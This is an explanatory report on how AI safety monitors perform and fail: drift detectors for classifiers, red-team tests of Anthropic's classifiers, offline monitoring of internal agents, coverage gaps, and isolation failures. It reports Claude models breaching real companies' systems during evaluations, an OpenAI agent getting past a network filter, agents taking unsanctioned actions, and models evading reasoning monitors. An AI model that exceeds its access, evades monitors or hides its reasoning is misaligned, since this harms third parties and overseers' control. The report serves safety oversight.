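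The detector succeeded in 694 tests (86.8%). The other tests failed because of false alarms, not missed changes, as the detector raised an alarm either too early or on the unchanged stream as well. With a window of 100, it needed about 40 new prompts on average to detect a change. Its speed depended on the combination of classifier and change. For reworded harmful prompts, the average over both windows was 28 prompts with DeBERTa, a small classifier, and 86 with ShieldGemma, a large one. For the optimised text, it was 37 with DeBERTa and 28 with ShieldGemma.

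These results overstate how useful the detector would be. The reference prompts were harmless and most of the new ones harmful, so the traffic changed from entirely harmless to mostly harmful at a single point. Leong states that the test measures detection of this constructed change, not of a loss of accuracy. In a simulation with a smaller, constant share of new prompts, the KS detector detected the change at least 80% of the time only when that share reached 20%. Two older methods that accumulate small deviations needed a share of only 4%, but took over 900 prompts to detect the change. In the example of a million requests, 0.01% are harmful. Even if attacks became a hundred times more common, their share would be 1%, which is below what any of these detectors reliably detected. The detectors are better suited to detecting changes in ordinary traffic, which can also shift a monitor's false-positive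 rate.

The detector's own false-positive rate ranged from 2.0% to 9.5% across classifiers. It raises alarms on streams of 500 prompts, and a million requests a day fill 2,000 such streams, so at these rates an operator would get 40 to 190 false warnings a day. The true rates are uncertain because each threshold came from only 50 streams, which included the same 500 prompts as the streams used to measure false alarms.

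Mixed traffic raises the false-positive rate further. Leong tested DeBERTa on a mix of general questions, code, creative writing and long conversations, all of which it had scored as safe. The rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%, and recalibrating on a representative sample reduced it to 2.6%. One of the two older methods raised false alarms on nearly every mixed stream in one run but on only 6.6% of them in another, and Leong did not resolve the contradiction.

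Leong collected 22 harmful prompts that had been altered until DeBERTa rated them safe. The detector that monitored DeBERTa's scores failed in 38 of 40 tests, because successful attacks get the same low scores as harmless prompts. Some of the successes in the main test are also doubtful, because the test software cut every text to its first 1,000 characters. This removed the harmful passage from 200 of the 300 long texts, so the detector was responding mainly to the harmless text around it.

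The study is a single-author preprint, and its main experiment is less than a quarter of the size Leong preregistered. The current version corrects nineteen errors in the previous one, though the main detection result barely changed.

Leong also tried to adapt the monitor automatically after an alarm. The method, conformal prediction, gives each prompt a set of possible labels that should contain the correct one 90% of the time. After a change, the system gives more weight to the old calibration prompts that resemble the new traffic. It estimates resemblance by training a simple model to tell old prompts from new ones by their activations. For three of the four classifiers, this model separated the two groups perfectly, so the system gave every old prompt the same minimum weight. This amounts to no adaptation, and nothing in the system's output indicated the failure.

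Reducing the activations to 32 numbers per prompt raised the share of label sets containing the correct label on the public jailbreaks, from 55.5% to 88.5% with one of the large classifiers and from 69.0% to 89.5% with the other. Leong did not measure this improvement for other changes, and all the calibration prompts were harmless while all the new ones were harmful. An operator who receives such an alarm therefore has better reason to collect and label a sample of the new traffic than to let the system adjust itself.

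## What is known about monitors in use at AI companies?

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published some of the most detailed figures on monitors in use. They cover the share of live traffic that its monitors flag and the results of organised attacks on those monitors. Neither gives a detection rate on live traffic, because nobody knows how many harmful requests the traffic contained.

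### Live traffic and laboratory tests

Cunningham and colleagues compared four monitoring systems that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The oldest has one classifier for the user's request and another for the model's answer. The second, an exchange classifier, reads the answer together with the request. The third is a cascade of a small exchange classifier and a larger one, and the fourth is the combination of probe and classifier built for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

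They measured how much live traffic each system refused. They also had red-teamers, people who attack a system to test it, try to get answers to eight forbidden questions. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew out answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as full as an unprotected model's.

| System | Live traffic refused | Red-team attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per million attempts |
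|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 0.073% | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
| Exchange classifier | 0.038% | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 |
| Two-stage cascade | 0.036% | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |
| Probe and classifier | 0.050% | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 |

The newest system has the lowest vulnerability rate, but that rate is based on a single vulnerability. If the oldest system's rate still applied, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The systems also guarded different models, and the researchers changed the questions and the payments to red-teamers between tests.

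The result of such a test also depends on who attacks. No red-teamer in the paid programme found a single method that got the two-stage cascade to answer all eight questions in full, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

The newest system's refusal rate on live traffic was 0.05%, measured in a trial in which it scored traffic without acting on it. The researchers' own version of the original design refused 0.073%, and the two intermediate systems refused less than the newest. The paper compares the 0.05% with the 0.38% reported for the original system, which makes the fall in refusals look much larger. The newest system's clearest advantage is that it adds only 3.5% as much computation as the oldest system did. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that this is about 1% of the computation needed to run the model.

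The researchers had set the thresholds for the first two systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Both systems refused a smaller share of live traffic. By contrast, false alarms multiplied on real prompts for the jailbreak detectors calibrated on curated instructions. The two systems' lower refusal rate may also mean fewer detections.

Detection rates come only from laboratory tests. In one, Cunningham and colleagues ran their classifiers on about 7,000 stored exchanges from red-teamers, setting each threshold to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded against a probe that reads every layer of the model. They counted an attack as stopped if the probe raised an alarm at any point in the answer, which they acknowledge may understate the success rate. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate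 classifiers did, so its false-positive rate would be higher for a laboratory's staff than for the general public.

Anthropic reported that jailbreaks succeeded against the original system 4.4% of the time in automated tests, down from 86% without classifiers. Comparing the 4.4% with the next system's 1.4% does not measure progress, because the attacks were different.

The stored exchanges also provided some evidence that different kinds of monitor make different mistakes. The probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other, and combining the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks than either did alone. The researchers chose the weights for the combination using the test data, which favours the combination, but equal weights worked almost as well.

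Other published figures on live monitoring are counts. Anthropic's Transparency Hub lists 15,079 child-safety reports to NCMEC, the American clearing house for such cases, in the first half of 2026. Of these, 12,614 came from comparing files with known illegal images and 2,018 from a classifier that looks for new ones. Like a flag rate, these counts don't give the false-positive rate or the detection rate.

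### What companies report about their internal agents

AI companies also monitor the agents that do their own research and programming. Much of this monitoring is offline, meaning that a separate model reads records of the agents' work after it is done. The model flags suspicious records for human reviewers, who decide whether to respond. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a 2026 study from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, examined what companies had disclosed about such systems. It found published information from only two, Anthropic and OpenAI, and concluded that outsiders could not assess the overall effectiveness of either system. The count may be out of date, since Tech Policy Press' *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale* reports that Google DeepMind has published a roadmap for monitoring its own agents.

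Both companies test their monitors with synthetic attacks, which are constructed records of harmful actions that a misaligned agent might take. Anthropic reports how often its monitor flags these attacks. But later filters can discard a flagged record before any person reads it, and Anthropic does not report how many attacks reach the reviewers.

The missing figures matter because losses at successive stages multiply. Let $c$ be the share of the agents' work that is monitored, $f$ the share of attacks in it that the monitor flags, $r$ the share of flagged attacks that the filters pass on, and $e$ the share of those that reviewers escalate. If attacks are equally common in monitored and unmonitored work, then

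$$\text{share of attacks escalated}=c\,f\,r\,e.$$

Suppose a company publishes a flag rate of 90% for synthetic attacks. If it monitors 80% of its agents' work, the filters pass on 70% of the flagged attacks, and reviewers escalate 80% of what they receive, the whole process catches about 40% of attacks (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8). An agent that knew which work was unmonitored could lower that share further.

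OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every record that employees had flagged independently. GovAI objects that this proves little if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour. Suppose agents misbehave 100 times, 20 times obviously and 80 times subtly, and employees notice only the obvious cases. A monitor that flags all 20 obvious cases and eight of the subtle ones would catch everything the employees noticed but miss 72% of the misbehaviour.

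The evidence would be weaker still if there were few cases. Even for the kind of case that employees notice, a monitor that catches ten out of ten could have a detection rate as low as 74%, at 95% confidence.

GovAI asks companies to report four measurements:

- the share of model outputs that they monitor, for each type of deployment
- the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review
- the share of those that reviewers escalate
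- the time between an attack and its detection

In the formula, the first three figures are $c$, the product $fr$, and $e$. GovAI also asks companies to make synthetic attacks resemble the real ones they fear, because otherwise the second and third figures are weak evidence about real attacks. Synthetic attacks, like test cases inserted into live traffic, cannot reveal a weakness to a kind of harm that nobody thought to include.

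Anthropic's experience shows why the accuracy of human reviewers needs measuring too. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes automated monitors that check the company's training environments, the simulated tasks on which it trains models, for flaws that reward cheating. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic was also producing environments faster than it could vet them. In April 2026 it froze changes for about a month and flagged over 10% of the environments in use during that time. It has since begun to tighten the criteria for dismissing a flag.

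### The lack of common standards

Companies have no agreed standard for such reports. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, collected the views of practitioners for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They held three workshops in 2025, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and reviewed 87 papers. They count any measurement of an AI system after its release as monitoring.

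They sort monitoring into six categories by what it checks: whether the system still works as intended, whether its infrastructure provides consistent service, how people interact with it, whether it is secure against attack and misuse, whether it complies with the rules, and what its large-scale effects are.

Some problems affected every category. Participants wanted trusted guidelines and said it was often unclear what to monitor, how to monitor it, or what to do when a monitor detects an anomaly. One participant said that recording uncertainty in monitoring results is "extremely important" but that people ignore it. Other obstacles included cost, competitive pressure, a shortage of qualified staff, and the difficulty of scaling human review as fast as the systems it covers.

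Privacy and confidentiality limit how companies and researchers can measure a monitor's errors. Reviewing a random sample of unflagged conversations means reading private messages from users who have probably done nothing wrong. Companies may also be unable to share logs with outside researchers, because the logs contain personal data or because the companies have promised business customers confidentiality.

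Rao and colleagues recorded what practitioners find difficult but did not measure any monitor's performance, so their study cannot show how common or serious these problems are. Infrastructure and compliance received less attention than the other categories in both the workshops and the literature. Yet several of the failures companies disclosed in 2026 began with a wrong setting in the infrastructure around a model.

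### Traffic that the classifiers never received

A false-positive rate or detection rate applies only to the traffic that a monitor receives. Some gaps in coverage are deliberate. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are identical except that Fable 5 has broader blocking classifiers, and that only invited organisations can use Mythos 5.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes another gap, this one accidental, which Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report. Anthropic pays contractors to converse with its models and rate the answers. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on this traffic, about 133 million exchanges by roughly 50,000 people. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking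 and the logging that would have brought suspicious exchanges to a reviewer.

The failed assumption was that the classifiers covered all the traffic they were meant to. A labelled test request sent through the contractors' platform would have exposed the fault immediately. Improving the classifiers would have made no difference, and neither would counting alarms on this traffic, since a monitor that is switched off raises as few alarms as one that receives only harmless requests.

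Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything the contractors had written. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and another 378 came from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found no clear misuse, although a few conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

This is reassuring to the extent that Claude Sonnet 5 flags harmful transcripts reliably, because staff would not have seen any it missed. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk. It still corrected its rating of the risk its models had posed in February 2026 from "very low" to "low", and wrote that similar undiscovered problems are now more likely.

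### Evaluations that were connected to the internet

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The models were doing exercises that required them to break into a machine on a simulated network and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic had switched off the models' cybersecurity safeguards to measure what they could do, so safety depended on keeping the exercises isolated.

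The environment was connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic, which believed it was offline, and Irregular, the company that ran the exercises. Security Affairs' *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* reports that neither company knew about the connection until Anthropic began a review in the week of 23 July.

The same mistake may have disabled a second safeguard, the model's restraint, which would make this a common-cause failure. The instructions told Claude it had no internet access, and Anthropic believes this may have led it to doubt that the systems it found were real. Anthropic also attributes the behaviour to the models, which appear to have explained away evidence that they were on the real internet and to have been willing to cause harm to complete a narrow task.

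Anthropic's monitoring did not catch the incidents as they happened. Anthropic watched some high-risk evaluations in real time, but for most it only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling can easily miss such rare events. Tarre (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests*, reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found the three incidents in six of them. A random sample of 10% of the runs would have had a 47% chance of including any of the six, and a 1% sample a 6% chance.

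A wider search then found a fourth incident, which had taken place in January but was discovered only in August. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models that reached the open internet* describes a two-stage search whose first stage selected 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9% of the total, for closer examination. A person would need about 85 working years to read these at one minute each, so Anthropic used its own models for much of the work.

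Anthropic acknowledged that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It paused the external evaluations and made several changes before resuming them:

- A classifier now checks in real time for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.
- Anthropic and its partners are to verify before every evaluation that the environment is isolated, and to test beforehand whether the model can get out.
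- Prompts are to instruct the model not to use the internet instead of telling it that there is none, so that the instruction still applies if the isolation fails.
- Anthropic moved its own high-risk cybersecurity tests to stronger isolation and extended offline monitoring to most other internal uses of its most advanced agents.

Anthropic built a similar classifier for some of its training environments, but modified it to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it. A model in training may learn to avoid alarms instead of the actions that cause them. Monitors of fixed machines do not have this problem, since a pressure sensor, for example, does not change how the pressure behaves.

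Isolation can also fail when nobody has misconfigured it. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that, in September 2026, an OpenAI agent in a training run got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. The failed assumption was that the filter blocked every connection it was meant to. OpenAI stopped the run and paused other training and tool use with its most capable models while it worked on more safeguards.

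An evaluation by UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, depended on a different assumption, that agents deliberately given internet access would stay within the exercise. The institute ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times, and in ten runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Correct isolation settings would not have prevented this, because the task required a connection. A monitor for such a task has to distinguish permitted from forbidden actions, which is harder than detecting any connection.

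### The delay before discovery

GovAI asks companies to report the delay between an attack and its detection. Public accounts of incidents often emphasise a shorter delay, from discovery to containment. UK AISI contained its incident within about an hour of discovering it. When Anthropic learned in April 2026 that a few contractors had used its models without authorisation, it stopped them within 90 minutes, but The Next Web reports that the access had been open for several weeks. The January incident went unnoticed for about seven months, until long after the evaluation had ended.

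A response time of 90 minutes is weak evidence of protection if discovery takes weeks. Relying on it alone is like counting the delay of the brakes in the braking example but not the time the car took to detect the obstacle.

The cause of a late discovery also matters because it affects which remedy would work. In a follow-up letter, Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress asked Anthropic whether anyone had noticed unusual network traffic before 23 July, whether anyone had collected network logs, and who was responsible for reviewing them. The office noted that Anthropic's earlier reply had not answered these questions. If logs existed and nobody read them, the remedy is to check them automatically, but even a perfect classifier would not have helped if there were no logs to check.

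### Reasoning that becomes harder to monitor

Some monitors read the reasoning that a language model writes before it acts. In September 2026, OpenAI stated that the reasoning of its model GPT-6 Astra had become harder to monitor, but that evasion occurred mostly in adversarial tests. These tests are designed to provoke evasion, so their results do not show how often it happens in ordinary use. The results are still relevant to safety, because these monitors matter most when a model has reason to evade them.

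A better monitor would help only if the model's reasoning still contains the evidence. Otherwise, the operator needs to monitor something else, such as the model's actions or activations.

Anthropic tries not to reward or penalise a model for what it writes in its reasoning, because doing so could teach the model to hide what it is doing. In 2026 it found that several misconfigurations had caused a fraction of its training runs to do this by accident, and it has since added technical safeguards against a recurrence. A developer that relies on reading a model's reasoning therefore also has to check how each version was trained, because a new version's reasoning may be less informative than that of the version on which the monitor was tested.
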